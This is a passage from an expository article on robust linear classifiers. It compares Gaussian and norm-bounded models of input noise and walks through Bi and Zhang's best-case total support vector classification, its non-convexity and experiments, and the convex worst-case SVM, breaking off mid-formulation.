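# Norm-bounded input uncertainty in place of Gaussian noise in robust linear classifiers

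## Linear classifiers, noisy inputs and two ways to describe the noise

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of their features. The usual training methods treat the recorded features as exact, but they are often wrong. Instruments have limited precision, people fill in missing values with estimates, and sometimes an opponent deliberately alters an input. Accounting for these errors during training requires a description of them. One option is a probability distribution, most often a Gaussian (the bell curve), under which small errors are common and large ones rare. The other is a bound, which assumes only that the true input lies within some fixed distance of the recorded one. Many robust classifiers use a bound instead of a Gaussian. This sometimes makes training easier and sometimes makes no difference, but a badly chosen bound can make the classifier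 worse.

### The classifier and its losses

Write an input as a vector x of d numbers, with a label y that is either +1 or −1. The classifier consists of a weight vector w and an offset b, and its prediction is the sign of w·x + b. The points where w·x + b = 0 form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. Multiplying by the label gives the score:

score = y(w·x + b)

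The score is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the input moves further onto the correct side. Dividing it by ‖w‖, the Euclidean length of w, gives the distance to the boundary.

Training means choosing w and b to make some loss small over the training examples. The obvious loss is the number of mistakes, but minimising that count is computationally intractable, as Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, in *Robust Optimization*, a textbook on optimisation with uncertain data, point out. The common substitute is the hinge loss:

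hinge loss = max(0, 1 − score)

The hinge loss is zero when the score is at least 1 and increases linearly as the score falls below 1. An example with a score between 0 and 1 is on the correct side but still has a positive loss. A misclassified example has a loss greater than 1, so the total hinge loss is at least the number of misclassified examples.

The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), is similar to the hinge loss but smooth, and it stays above zero however high the score. It comes from a probability model in which the label y has probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Bi and Zhang, in *Support Vector Classification with Input Data Uncertainty* (2004), start from this model but switch to the hinge loss because the logistic model works poorly when the input determines the label with certainty.

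A support vector machine (SVM) is the linear classifier that minimises

½‖w‖² + C · (sum of the hinge losses)

where C is a positive constant that the user picks. The first term favours a short w. The strip between the lines w·x + b = 1 and w·x + b = −1 has width 2/‖w‖, so a short w means a wide strip, called the margin. The second term charges for every example that falls inside the strip or on the wrong side of it. A large C puts the training examples first, and a small C puts the wide margin first. Some authors attach a constant λ to the first term instead, which comes to the same thing after rescaling.

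### Where input error comes from

Bi and Zhang consider call-routing software that classifies sentences transcribed, with mistakes, by a speech recogniser, and image classifiers whose features come from error-prone image processing. Many such systems also estimate how reliable each output is, but ordinary training ignores these estimates. Couellan and Jan (2017), in *Feature uncertainty bounding schemes for large robust nonlinear SVM classifiers*, add measurements of living cells, which move under the microscope and have details smaller than its resolution. Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, deal mainly with missing values, which can be estimated from the other features, but only with some uncertainty. They also mention handwritten digits, where a 7 is still a 7 if it is slightly shifted, rotated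 or slanted. These variations aren't errors in the data, but the same mathematics applies because a whole set of inputs shares one label.

The remaining source of input noise is deliberate tampering. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses a typical set-up, in which an attacker can alter the inputs but not the labels, and the Euclidean norm of the alteration stays below a constant that the user chooses.

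In all these cases, Δ denotes the perturbation, the difference between the recorded input and its true or later value. This definition covers two different situations. In the first, the training inputs contain errors and later inputs are clean, so the aim is to find the boundary that the true points would have produced. In the second, the training inputs are accurate but later inputs are not, as when an attacker alters them after deployment. The boundary must then be far enough from the training points that a displaced input still falls on the correct side. A method designed for one situation may be quite wrong for the other.

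Noise can also affect training and testing equally. Bi and Zhang report more accurate predictions from modelling the noise, and they call it non-rigorous to argue that a standard classifier should be fine in this case because the noise will have similar effects in both stages. The argument has some merit when every input is equally noisy, because the classifier is then trained on the same kind of data it will be used to classify. It is weaker when some inputs are much less reliable than others and the user knows which.

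### Gaussian noise

The simplest Gaussian model adds an independent error to each feature, with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ for every feature. The probability density of a perturbation Δ is then proportional to exp(−‖Δ‖²/2σ²), so it depends only on the length of Δ, not its direction.

Replacing x by x + Δ changes a linear classifier's score by y(w·Δ), so this noise affects the classifier only through w·Δ. That is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, w₁Δ₁ + … + w_dΔ_d, so it is also Gaussian, with mean zero. The variances of the terms add to w₁²σ² + … + w_d²σ² = σ²‖w‖², so the standard deviation is σ‖w‖, which does not depend explicitly on the number of features.

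If some features are noisier than others, or their errors are correlated, a covariance matrix Σ replaces the single σ. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each feature's error, and its other entries are the covariances between pairs of errors. The change in score is still Gaussian, but its variance is now wᵀΣw, a fact that Shivaswamy and colleagues use. If Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, the variance is σ²‖w‖², as before.

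These formulas are convenient, but using them requires a good reason to assume the noise is Gaussian. Ben-Tal and colleagues accept that assumption for noise in communications, where many small independent disturbances add up and the central limit theorem applies. They are doubtful elsewhere, because identifying a general distribution over many dimensions takes an unrealistic number of observations. In practice people guess a convenient form, and the effect of a wrong guess is hard to assess.

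Ben-Tal and colleagues also object that an instrument's specification describes how readings scatter around a true value, while someone training a classifier has the reading and wants to know how the true value might scatter around it. This second distribution also depends on which true values were likely in the first place. For a one-off problem with fixed but unknown data, they think it probably makes no sense to speak of such a distribution at all. One can still say that the true value lies in some interval around the reading, provided nothing very unusual happened during the measurement.

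Couellan and Jan also doubt that users know the distribution, but they allow that users may be able to obtain the mean and variance, or just the magnitude of the error, which is all a bound requires.

### Norm balls and ellipsoids

A norm measures the length of a vector, and a norm ball of radius ρ is the set of perturbations whose length is at most ρ. Most work in this field uses one of three norms.

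The Euclidean norm ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares, and its ball is a disc in two dimensions and a solid sphere in three. It suits errors with no preferred direction. The maximum norm ‖Δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry, and its ball is a square or cube. It suits features that each have their own tolerance, as when every reading is accurate to within half a degree. The sum norm ‖Δ‖₁ adds up the absolute entries, and its ball is a diamond in two dimensions. It suits a fixed total error that may fall on one feature or spread over several. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen, 2026) gives each training example its own radius, so the ball can be large for a doubtful measurement and small or absent for a good one.

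An ellipsoid is a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions. Given a covariance matrix Σ, it is the set of perturbations with

ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ ≤ γ²

where γ is a plain number that sets the overall size. With Σ = σ²I the ellipsoid is a Euclidean ball of radius γσ.

The ball limits where the true input can be but does not assign probabilities to its points. The true input could always be at the centre or always at the edge. Ben-Tal and colleagues make the link to probability precise by requiring a constraint to hold with high probability under every distribution on a given set. These include distributions that put all their weight on a single point, so the constraint must hold at every point of the set. A bound can therefore be read as a probability model in which only the set of possible errors is known.

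### How far a bounded perturbation can move the score

For a Gaussian, the relevant quantity was the standard deviation of w·Δ. For a ball it is the largest value that w·Δ can take, and this has a neat form. Define the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, as the largest value of w·u over all vectors u of length at most one. Every Δ in a ball of radius ρ equals ρu for some such u, so

largest w·Δ over the ball = ρ‖w‖∗

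That is the whole proof, but it is only useful if one can calculate the dual norm.

For the Euclidean norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives w·Δ ≤ ‖w‖‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ‖w‖. Equality holds at Δ = ρw/‖w‖, which points along w, so the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

If the maximum norm of Δ is at most ρ, no entry of Δ exceeds ρ in absolute value, so w·Δ is at most ρ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). This bound is reached when each entry of Δ is ρ or −ρ, with the same sign as the matching weight. The dual of the maximum norm is therefore the sum norm, |w₁| + … + |w_d|.

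When the sum norm of the perturbation is at most ρ, the most damaging perturbation puts the full amount on the feature with the largest absolute weight. This changes the classifier's score by ρ times the largest |w_j|, which is the max norm of w.

Wang and Pardalos (2014), in *A Survey of Support Vector Machines with Uncertainties*, derive all three from Hölder's inequality, which pairs the norms with exponents p and q when 1/p + 1/q = 1. The general bound w·Δ ≤ ‖Δ‖‖w‖∗ holds for any norm, and VinUniversity's *Dual norm* (2023), a page from an online algebra textbook, presents it as a generalised Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Wang and Pardalos also treat the case where each feature j has its own half-width s_j, so the largest value of w·Δ is s₁|w₁| + … + s_d|w_d|.

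For the ellipsoid, Shivaswamy and colleagues substitute Δ = Σ^(1/2)v, where Σ^(1/2) is the matrix square root of Σ, which turns the ellipsoid into the ball ‖v‖ ≤ γ. Then w·Δ = (Σ^(1/2)w)·v, and by Cauchy–Schwarz its maximum is γ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖, or γ√(wᵀΣw). The factor √(wᵀΣw) is the standard deviation of w·Δ under Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, so chance-constrained classifiers can measure their radii in standard deviations.

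A ball contains −Δ whenever it contains Δ, so the smallest value of w·Δ is −ρ‖w‖∗. An example's score can therefore rise or fall by any amount up to ρ‖w‖∗. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) uses the same argument for a much newer type of model, with a proof that finds the lowest score over a perturbation ball by Cauchy–Schwarz.

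### A worked example

Take w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0 and an input x = (1, 1) with label +1. The score is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and the hinge loss is zero. The logistic loss is about 0.22. The Euclidean length of w is exactly 1, so the score is also the distance to the boundary. With a radius of ρ = 0.5 the three balls give:

| Norm of the ball | Dual norm of w | Most harmful Δ | Range of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
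| Euclidean | 1.0 | (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| Maximum | 1.4 | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Sum | 0.8 | (0, −0.5) | 1.0 to 1.8 |

The classifier labels every point in all three balls correctly, but the hinge loss at the worst point is 0.1 for the Euclidean ball, 0.3 for the maximum-norm ball and still zero for the sum-norm ball. A radius of 0.5 represents a different amount of uncertainty in each norm, since the square contains the disc and the disc contains the diamond.

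If the noise is instead Gaussian with σ = 0.5, the score is Gaussian with mean 1.4 and standard deviation 0.5. It falls below 1, where the hinge loss starts, if it drops by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which has probability about 0.21. It falls below 0.9, the lowest value the Euclidean ball allows, with probability about 0.16. Misclassification, which was impossible with the ball, requires a drop of more than 2.8 standard deviations and has probability about 0.003.

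The same method applies when the features have unequal noise. If the errors are independent, with standard deviations of 0.5 for the first feature and 0.2 for the second, then wᵀΣw = 0.09 + 0.0256 = 0.1156 and the score has a standard deviation of 0.34. With an ellipsoid and γ = 1, the score can drop by up to one standard deviation, to 1.06. With a rectangle of half-widths 0.5 and 0.2, it can drop by up to 0.46, because the rectangle also contains the corner where both errors are at their limits.

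Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and a Euclidean ball of radius ρ = 0.5 are different assumptions. In two dimensions, only about 39% of the Gaussian perturbations fall inside the ball. In d dimensions, the typical length of the noise is about σ√d, so with 10,000 features it is around 50, and the ball contains practically none of the perturbations. Yet if ‖w‖ = 1, the standard deviation of the score is still 0.5, which is also the most that a perturbation in the ball can change the score. The ball can therefore match the size of the noise's effect on the score even when it is a very poor description of where the noisy inputs are.

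The maximum norm errs in the other direction, by being too pessimistic. If a w of length 1 is spread evenly over 10,000 features, each weight is 0.01 in size. A maximum-norm ball of radius 0.5 can then shift the score by 50, a hundred times the Gaussian standard deviation, because it allows every error to push the score the same way. How pessimistic this is depends on the problem. Ben-Tal and colleagues tested a constraint from a standard linear-programming problem, in which a handful of large terms dominate, with errors of up to 0.1% in its uncertain coefficients. In the worst case, the constraint was violated by 450% of its right-hand side. With independent random errors of the same maximum size, it was violated half the time, and the average violation was 125%.

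## Bi and Zhang's 2004 classifier: a bound in place of the Gaussian penalty

Bi and Zhang start from a Gaussian model of input noise and replace it with a ball partway through the derivation, which makes their paper useful for seeing what the substitution changes. The resulting method, total support vector classification, is a best-case classifier, meaning that training may move each input within its ball to the point where it is easiest to classify. They designed it for noisy training inputs and clean later inputs.

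### The hidden true input

In Bi and Zhang's model, a true input x′ and its label y come from some distribution. Noise that does not depend on the label then turns x′ into the recorded input x. The user sees x and y but never x′, and supplies an estimate σ of how noisy each input is, which can vary between inputs.

Many different true inputs could have produced the same record, so the probability of observing x and y adds up all of them:

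p(x, y) = ∫ p(x′) p(y | x′) p(x | x′) dx′

Here p(x′) is the density of true inputs, p(y | x′) is the probability of the label under the classifier, and p(x | x′) is the density of the noise. Maximum likelihood, the usual statistical procedure, chooses the w and b that maximize the product of these probabilities over all training examples.

Bi and Zhang regard this as the principled method, but they don't use it. The integral usually leads to a complicated problem, and a support vector machine has no probability p(y | x′) to put into it. Instead they treat each hidden x′ as one more unknown to estimate, and replace the integral by the largest value of the expression inside it:

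largest value over x′ of p(x′) p(y | x′) p(x | x′)

Bi and Zhang argue that large values dominate the integral, so both methods favour a classifier for which some plausible true input fits the label. When an input is very noisy, p(x | x′) is nearly flat, so an x′ far from x is penalised only slightly and the example hardly constrains the classifier. When an input is precise, x′ has to stay close to x and the classifier has to fit the example. Bi and Zhang concede that the integral is better when the noise model is right. But users often cannot estimate σ accurately, and when the noise model is wrong, the integral is not necessarily better.

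The table shows how far the two methods agree, using the loss (the negative log-likelihood, without constants) for one misclassified input and one correctly classified input. The calculation assumes the logistic model, true inputs that are all equally likely in advance, and Gaussian noise that gives the score a standard deviation of 2.

| Recorded score | Ignoring the noise | Integrating over x′ | Maximising over x′ |
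|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 1.49 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Both methods reduce the loss of the misclassified input, since the true input may be on the correct side of the boundary. Integration doubles the loss of the correctly classified input, because the true input may be on the wrong side, while maximisation lowers that loss slightly. Maximisation can never increase an example's loss, because x′ = x is always one of the options, so the final classifier is also optimistic about noise.

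### From a squared penalty to a ball

For Gaussian noise, the negative logarithm of p(x | x′) is ‖x − x′‖²/2σ² plus a constant. Taking logarithms therefore turns the maximisation into a minimisation, in which each example contributes

smallest value over x′ of [ loss at x′ + ‖x − x′‖²/2σ² ]

The second term is the Gaussian penalty. It grows as an input moves away from its recorded position, and it grows more slowly when σ is large.

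Bi and Zhang first write this down for regression, where y is a number and the loss is a squared error. In that case the inner minimum has a simple form. If r = w·x − y is the prediction error and τ is the standard deviation of the noise in y, the minimum is

r² / 2(τ² + σ²‖w‖²)

so a noisier input counts for less. (Integrating over x′ would add ½ ln(τ² + σ²‖w‖²), which penalises a long w.) The regression problem is closely related to total least squares, an older method that allows for errors in the inputs as well as in y. Engineers have used total least squares widely, and Bi and Zhang took the word "total" from it. Replacing the squared error with the logistic loss gives the version for classification.

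Bi and Zhang then replace the logistic loss with the hinge loss and the Gaussian penalty with the constraint ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ, where Δ = x′ − x.

Bi and Zhang's second change can also be read statistically, as in effect replacing Gaussian noise with uniform noise. If the noise is uniform over a ball of radius ρ, its density is constant inside the ball and zero outside. The negative logarithm of the density is then constant inside and infinite outside, so moves within the ball add no penalty and moves beyond it are impossible.

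Bi and Zhang give two reasons for replacing the Gaussian penalty with a bound. Researchers on total least squares often worked with bounded and ellipsoidal errors, and the resulting methods had found many practical uses. The bound also gives a more intuitive geometric picture. Neither reason concerns how real errors are distributed. They say that ρ has a similar effect to σ, but give no calculation to support this.

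The complete training problem is to minimise

½‖w‖² + C · (sum of the slacks ξ)

subject, for every example, to

y(w·(x + Δ) + b) ≥ 1 − ξ,  ξ ≥ 0,  ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ

Every example has its own ξ, ρ and Δ. The slack ξ is the amount by which an example's score may fall short of 1. Because the objective penalizes slack, each ξ ends up equal to the hinge loss at the perturbed input. Training minimizes the objective over the perturbations as well as w and b, so the perturbations are best-case ones.

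### Where each input moves

Bi and Zhang's Lemma 1 gives the best perturbation for any fixed classifier with w ≠ 0:

Δ = yρw/‖w‖

The proof treats each example separately, since each Δ affects only the slack of its own example. Moving an input by Δ changes its score by y(w·Δ), so its slack becomes max(0, 1 − score − y(w·Δ)). This is smallest when y(w·Δ) is largest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as before, the largest value of y(w·Δ) over the ball is ρ‖w‖, and the Δ in the lemma reaches it because y² = 1.

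The smallest possible slack is therefore max(0, 1 − score − ρ‖w‖). This removes Δ from the problem and leaves one condition for each example:

score + ρ‖w‖ ≥ 1 − ξ

The lemma gives one best move, and there may be others. If an input needs only a short move to reach a score of 1, any longer move in the same direction also gives zero slack.

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0 again, an input x = (0.5, 0.25) labelled +1 has a score of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so its ordinary hinge loss is 0.5. With ρ = 0.5, the lemma gives Δ = (0.3, 0.4), which moves the input to (0.8, 0.65). The score there is 0.48 + 0.52 = 1, so the loss is zero.

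Every positive example moves along w to the edge of its ball, and every negative example moves the opposite way, so the two classes move apart. Bi and Zhang's Theorem 1 states that the trained classifier separates these shifted points with the widest margin, or with the best compromise between margin and slack if the classes still overlap. One cannot shift the points in advance and then train an ordinary SVM, because the direction of the shift depends on w, which is not known until after training.

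Bi and Zhang argue that this helps because noise can make a problem look harder than it is. Two classes may be well separated in their true positions but overlap in the recorded data. Shifting the recorded points reconstructs an easier problem, which may have a good linear solution.

The shift also reduces the influence of unreliable points. Dividing the condition by ‖w‖ shows that an example has zero slack if its distance from the boundary, counted as negative on the wrong side, is at least 1/‖w‖ − ρ, where 1/‖w‖ is half the width of the margin. If ρ is larger than 1/‖w‖, the recorded input can be on the wrong side and still have zero slack. With ‖w‖ = 1 and ρ = 1.5, for example, it can be up to 0.5 beyond the boundary. This is useful if the record is that unreliable, but if the user has overestimated the error, training will fail to correct a real mistake.

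The same argument works for noise that is larger in some directions than others. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Classification under Input Uncertainty with Support Vector Machines* (2009), replaces the ball with an ellipsoid based on a covariance matrix Σ, and the term ρ‖w‖ becomes √(wᵀΣw).

### Solving the problem

Bi and Zhang's algorithm starts with every Δ at zero and alternates between two steps:

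1. Keep the perturbations fixed and train an ordinary SVM on the moved inputs x + Δ.
2. Keep w and b fixed and set each Δ to yρw/‖w‖.

The SVM step can use existing software, and the other step has a closed-form solution. Neither step can increase the objective, so its value converges, but not necessarily to the global minimum.

The problem is difficult because it is not convex. In a convex problem, every point on the straight line between two allowed solutions is also allowed, and any local minimum is a global minimum. The condition score + ρ‖w‖ ≥ 1 − ξ violates the first property. If a positive example lies at the origin, with ρ = 0.5, b = 0 and no slack, the condition reduces to 0.5‖w‖ ≥ 1. Then w = (2, 0) and w = (−2, 0) are both allowed, but the point halfway between them, w = 0, is not.

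Bi and Zhang's problem is non-convex because its constraint has a Euclidean norm on the larger side of an inequality. Shivaswamy and colleagues noted this in 2006, along with the fact that the alternating procedure finds only a local optimum. Their own constraint takes the same form when its radius is negative. Yang later proved the non-convexity formally and concluded that the problem is not a second-order cone program (SOCP), a type of convex problem that can require a norm to be smaller than a linear expression, but not larger. Bi and Zhang had written that one could recast their problem as an SOCP, although they expected the SOCP to be slow to solve.

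The algorithm could get stuck. The current w determines which way the inputs move, and the next SVM trains on the moved inputs. This tends to produce a w similar to the current one, even if a quite different boundary would have a lower objective.

Norton, Takeda and Mafusalov (2017), in *Optimistic Robust Optimization with Applications to Machine Learning*, place the method in a general family in which the perturbations help the person solving the problem instead of hindering them. They write Bi and Zhang's objective without the perturbations, as

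½‖w‖² + C · (sum of max(0, 1 − score − ρ‖w‖))

Their general solution method shows why alternating works. The difficulty comes from the term −ρ‖w‖, which is concave. The SVM step removes it by replacing ρ‖w‖ with the linear term ρ(w·v), where v is the current w divided by its length. By Cauchy–Schwarz, w·v is never more than ‖w‖, so the SVM step never overstates the benefit of moving the inputs, and any improvement it finds is real. Norton and colleagues tried this kind of scheme on two linear programs, where the first round brought most of the improvement and the solutions settled after about four or five rounds on average. For the classifier, Yang found it hard to choose a stopping rule, and instead ran a fixed number of rounds and kept the solution with the lowest total slack.

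For linear classifiers, Bi and Zhang also offer a convex alternative. Instead of adding ½‖w‖² to the objective, one can minimise the total slack with ‖w‖ limited to some constant γ. If the solution uses the full length, then ‖w‖ = γ, and the condition for each example becomes

score + γρ ≥ 1 − ξ

Since γρ is a constant, the norm no longer appears on the side of the constraint that made the problem non-convex, and standard software can find the global optimum. Bi and Zhang state that this gives exactly the same solution as the original problem for a suitable C. This is true if w has length γ in the solution, but large radii can prevent that. If every ρ is at least 1/γ, then w = 0 and b = 0 satisfy all the constraints with no slack, even though they classify nothing. In the original problem, the same choice has a slack of 1 for every example. The convex version is therefore safest when the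 radii are small compared with half the margin.

### Does a radius act like a standard deviation?

Bi and Zhang remark that ρ has a similar effect to σ. One can check this by combining the Gaussian penalty with the hinge loss and comparing the result with the one the ball gives.

Write u = 1 − score for the deficit of an example, and fix a w other than zero. If u is zero or negative, the loss is zero and there is no reason to move the input. If u is positive, the most efficient move is along yw/‖w‖, since any other direction raises the score less for the same distance. A move of length t lowers the deficit by t‖w‖, so the loss with the Gaussian penalty is

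smallest value over t ≥ 0 of [ max(0, u − t‖w‖) + t²/2σ² ]

As long as some deficit remains, moving slightly further reduces the deficit by ‖w‖ per unit of distance and increases the Gaussian penalty by t/σ² per unit. The two rates are equal at t = σ²‖w‖, where the move has reduced the deficit by σ²‖w‖².

If u is at least σ²‖w‖², the input moves by exactly this distance. The remaining deficit is u − σ²‖w‖² and the penalty is σ²‖w‖²/2. If u is smaller, the input needs to move only u/‖w‖ to remove its deficit, and the penalty for that is the whole loss. Altogether:

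loss with the Gaussian penalty = u − σ²‖w‖²/2, when u ≥ σ²‖w‖²

loss with the Gaussian penalty = u²/(2σ²‖w‖²), when 0 ≤ u ≤ σ²‖w‖²

This is a smoothed hinge, which starts as a parabola and continues as a straight line. The two pieces meet at u = σ²‖w‖², where both equal σ²‖w‖²/2. The ball gives something different:

loss with the ball = max(0, u − ρ‖w‖)

This loss is the ordinary hinge with its corner shifted by ρ‖w‖. The table below compares the two losses for ‖w‖ = 1 and σ = ρ = 0.5.

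| Deficit u | Ordinary hinge loss | With the Gaussian penalty | With the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.875 | 1.5 |

At u = 0.5, the Gaussian penalty removes a quarter of the loss, while the norm bound removes all of it. For larger deficits, the Gaussian penalty reduces the loss by 0.125 and the norm bound reduces it by 0.5.

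ρ and σ are therefore only qualitatively alike. Both describe how far to distrust a recorded input. If either is zero, the ordinary hinge loss returns, and if either is very large, the example has almost no influence. With ‖w‖ = 1 and σ = ρ = 2, a deficit of 2 gives a loss of 0.5 under the Gaussian penalty and zero under the ball. For large deficits, doubling σ quadruples the reduction in loss, while doubling ρ only doubles it. The two reductions are then equal when ρ = σ²‖w‖/2. With σ = 0.5 and ‖w‖ = 1, this gives ρ = 0.125, a quarter of σ. The conversion shifts during training because ‖w‖ changes.

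The penalties also differ in shape. The Gaussian penalty is positive for every positive deficit, so an example just inside the margin still slightly influences the boundary, whereas under the ball it has no influence until its deficit exceeds ρ‖w‖.

The ball also has an advantage that Bi and Zhang do not mention. The logistic loss and the Gaussian penalty are both negative log-probabilities, so it makes sense to add them. The hinge loss is not a negative log-probability, so there is no natural way to weight it against the penalty. Multiplying the hinge loss by C before adding the penalty, as an SVM would, changes the best move for an input with a large deficit to Cσ²‖w‖. The amount of noise that the classifier allows for then depends on C, which the user chose for another purpose. With the ball, moves up to ρ carry no penalty, and the largest move is ρ for every C.

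### Experiments with synthetic data and rotated digits

Bi and Zhang describe their method as superior to the standard SVM for problems with noisy input, based on two sets of experiments. In the synthetic experiments, they drew points uniformly from a square with sides of length 10 and labelled them by which side of a known boundary they fell on. The boundary was either the line x₁ = x₂ or a circle of radius 3. For the circle, they used a quadratic kernel, which lets an SVM draw curved boundaries.

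They then added Gaussian noise to the training inputs, with a σ for each input drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.8. (They write the covariance matrix as σ times the identity, which, taken literally, would make σ a variance and give standard deviations from about 0.32 to 0.89.) To create outliers, they took the 20% of examples closest to the boundary and gave half of them larger noise, with σ between 0.5 and 2. They tested each classifier on 10,000 clean examples and averaged the error over 50 trials.

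| Training examples | Line: ordinary SVM | Line: best-case | Circle: ordinary SVM | Circle: best-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9% | 6.1% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| 30 | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| 150 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The best-case classifier made fewer errors than the ordinary SVM in all ten comparisons. With the straight boundary, it made about a quarter to a third fewer errors. The absolute gain shrank from 2.8 percentage points with 20 training examples to 0.5 with 150.

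Bi and Zhang do not say how they set the radii in these experiments. If they derived each radius from the σ that had generated the noise, the best-case classifier knew which inputs were unreliable and the ordinary SVM did not. The results would then show that this knowledge is valuable, but would provide little evidence about the choice between a ball and a Gaussian. Bi and Zhang did not test a classifier with the Gaussian penalty, so their experiments cannot show whether replacing it improved or reduced accuracy. The experiments do show that a method based on bounded noise can work well on Gaussian noise, which has no bound.

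In the second set of experiments, Bi and Zhang trained linear classifiers to tell odd from even handwritten digits in the NIST database. They created uncertainty by rotating each digit by a random angle of up to 8 degrees in either direction. The test set had 2,000 digits, and they again ran 50 trials. The error fell from 24.35% to 23.00% with 100 training digits, and from 18.91% to 16.10% with 500.

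Here Bi and Zhang used a single radius for all digits and tuned it, arriving at 1.38 for the smaller training set and 1.43 for the larger. These radii do not directly measure the rotations. A rotation moves an image along a curve, while a ball of radius 1.4 allows changes in every direction, most of which no rotation could produce. A shared radius also does not identify the least reliable digits, and for a linear classifier it has much the same effect as changing C. Since Bi and Zhang do not report how they chose C for the ordinary SVM, some of the improvement may come from tuning. They expected better results from radii estimated separately for each digit.

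### Later tests with other kinds of noise

Yang repeated the synthetic experiment five years later, with ten training sets of each size and with C chosen by cross-validation, which means testing candidate values on held-out parts of the training data. Yang then changed the noise so that it moved inputs parallel to the boundary instead of across it. For the straight boundary, the average errors on clean test data were:

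| Noise | Training examples | Ordinary SVM | Best-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and Zhang's recipe | 50 | 5.79% | 4.21% |
| Bi and Zhang's recipe | 100 | 4.73% | 3.45% |
| Parallel to the boundary | 50 | 2.86% | 3.13% |
| Parallel to the boundary | 100 | 1.52% | 2.36% |

The first two rows support the 2004 result, although error rates varied between training sets, with standard deviations of more than 2 percentage points. The advantage disappears in the last two rows. Noise that runs parallel to a straight boundary doesn't change any input's score, so the best-case classifier corrects scores that were already right.

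Bi and Zhang's 2004 noise is Gaussian with no preferred direction, and only its size depends on the distance to the boundary. Yang, however, describes it as pushing inputs towards the other class, and uses this to explain the best-case classifier's success. Undirected noise can still have a similar effect on the examples that matter most. If the true classes do not overlap, an input on the wrong side of the true boundary can only have got there through noise, so moving it back is a correction. Bi and Zhang's recipe produces many such inputs because it puts the largest noise close to the boundary. Inputs that the noise pushed deeper into their own class usually have no hinge loss, so moving them further changes nothing.

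The thesis also reports results for noisy test inputs, which Bi and Zhang's tests did not cover. Yang added the same kind of noise to the test data and compared the best-case classifier, using a straight boundary, with the ordinary SVM. With 50 training examples, their errors were 11.62% and 12.00%; with 100, they were 11.58% and 11.96%. Most of the best-case classifier's advantage had disappeared. Much of the remaining error comes from test inputs that the noise has moved across the boundary, and a more accurate boundary cannot correct for this.

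Yang also compared six methods using kernel classifiers on banana, a standard artificial data set with two features and two curved, overlapping classes. The methods were ranked by their error on clean test data, with 1 as the best rank. When the noise pushed inputs towards the other class, the best-case classifier had an average rank of 1.9 and the ordinary SVM 3.2. When the noise had random directions, and the largest noise could fall on any input, the best-case classifier averaged 4.1 and the ordinary SVM 2.4. On a second data set, built from Titanic passenger records, the best-case classifier ranked below the ordinary SVM even when the noise pushed inputs towards the other class (4.2 against 3.7). Moving every input to its most favourable position therefore makes an assumption about the noise that knowing the size of the errors is not enough to justify.

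## The worst-case support vector machine

The worst-case support vector machine (SVM) reverses Bi and Zhang's assumption and supposes that every input will move to the point in its ball where it is hardest to classify. Trafalis and Gilbert (2006), in *Robust classification and regression using support vector machines*, studied SVM training under bounded perturbations, and both Wang and Pardalos and Norton and colleagues credit Trafalis with the worst-case classifier. Its objective differs from the best-case objective by a single sign, which makes the training problem convex and reverses the influence of unreliable inputs.

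### The objective

Within a Euclidean ball of radius ρ, an example's score is lowest at Δ = −yρw/‖w‖, exactly opposite to the move in Bi and Zhang's lemma. The score there is lower by ρ‖w‖, which gives:

largest hinge loss over the ball = max(0, 1 − score + ρ‖w‖)

The training problem is then to minimise

½‖w‖² + C · (sum of max(0, 1 − score + ρ‖w‖))

where each example may have its own ρ. (A disturbance budget, which limits the sum of the perturbation lengths over the whole training set, leads to a different problem.) The best-case objective is the same except that it has −ρ‖w‖ in place of +ρ‖w‖.

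The positive input (0.5, 0.25) from the earlier example has an ordinary hinge loss of 0.5, a best-case loss of 0, and a worst-case loss of 1. In the worst-case problem, an example stops contributing to the loss only when its score reaches 1 + ρ‖w‖. At that score, its distance from the boundary is 1/‖w‖ + ρ, and the whole ball is outside the margin.

For balls in other norms, the dual norm of w replaces ‖w‖ inside the hinge loss. Wang and Pardalos show that with the maximum norm or the sum norm, the problem becomes a linear program if the penalty outside the hinge loss uses the same dual norm, unsquared. A linear program is easier to solve than a problem with Euclidean norms.

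### Why the worst case is convex

For any fixed set of perturbations, the total hinge loss is a convex function of w and b. The worst-case loss is the pointwise maximum of these functions, so it is also convex. The best-case loss is their pointwise minimum, which often isn't convex.

The earlier example of a positive input at the origin, with ρ = 0.5 and b = 0, shows the difference. Its worst-case loss, 1 + 0.5‖w‖, is 2 at both w = (2, 0) and w = (−2, 0), and 1 at their midpoint. Its best-case loss, max(0, 1 − 0.5‖w‖), is 0 at both points and 1 at the midpoint. The worst-case objective has no such rise between two lower points, and its ½‖w‖² term ensures that only one w minimises it.

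To turn the problem into an SOCP, Nguyen and colleagues introduce a variable t that stands in for the length of w:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C · (sum of the slacks ξ)

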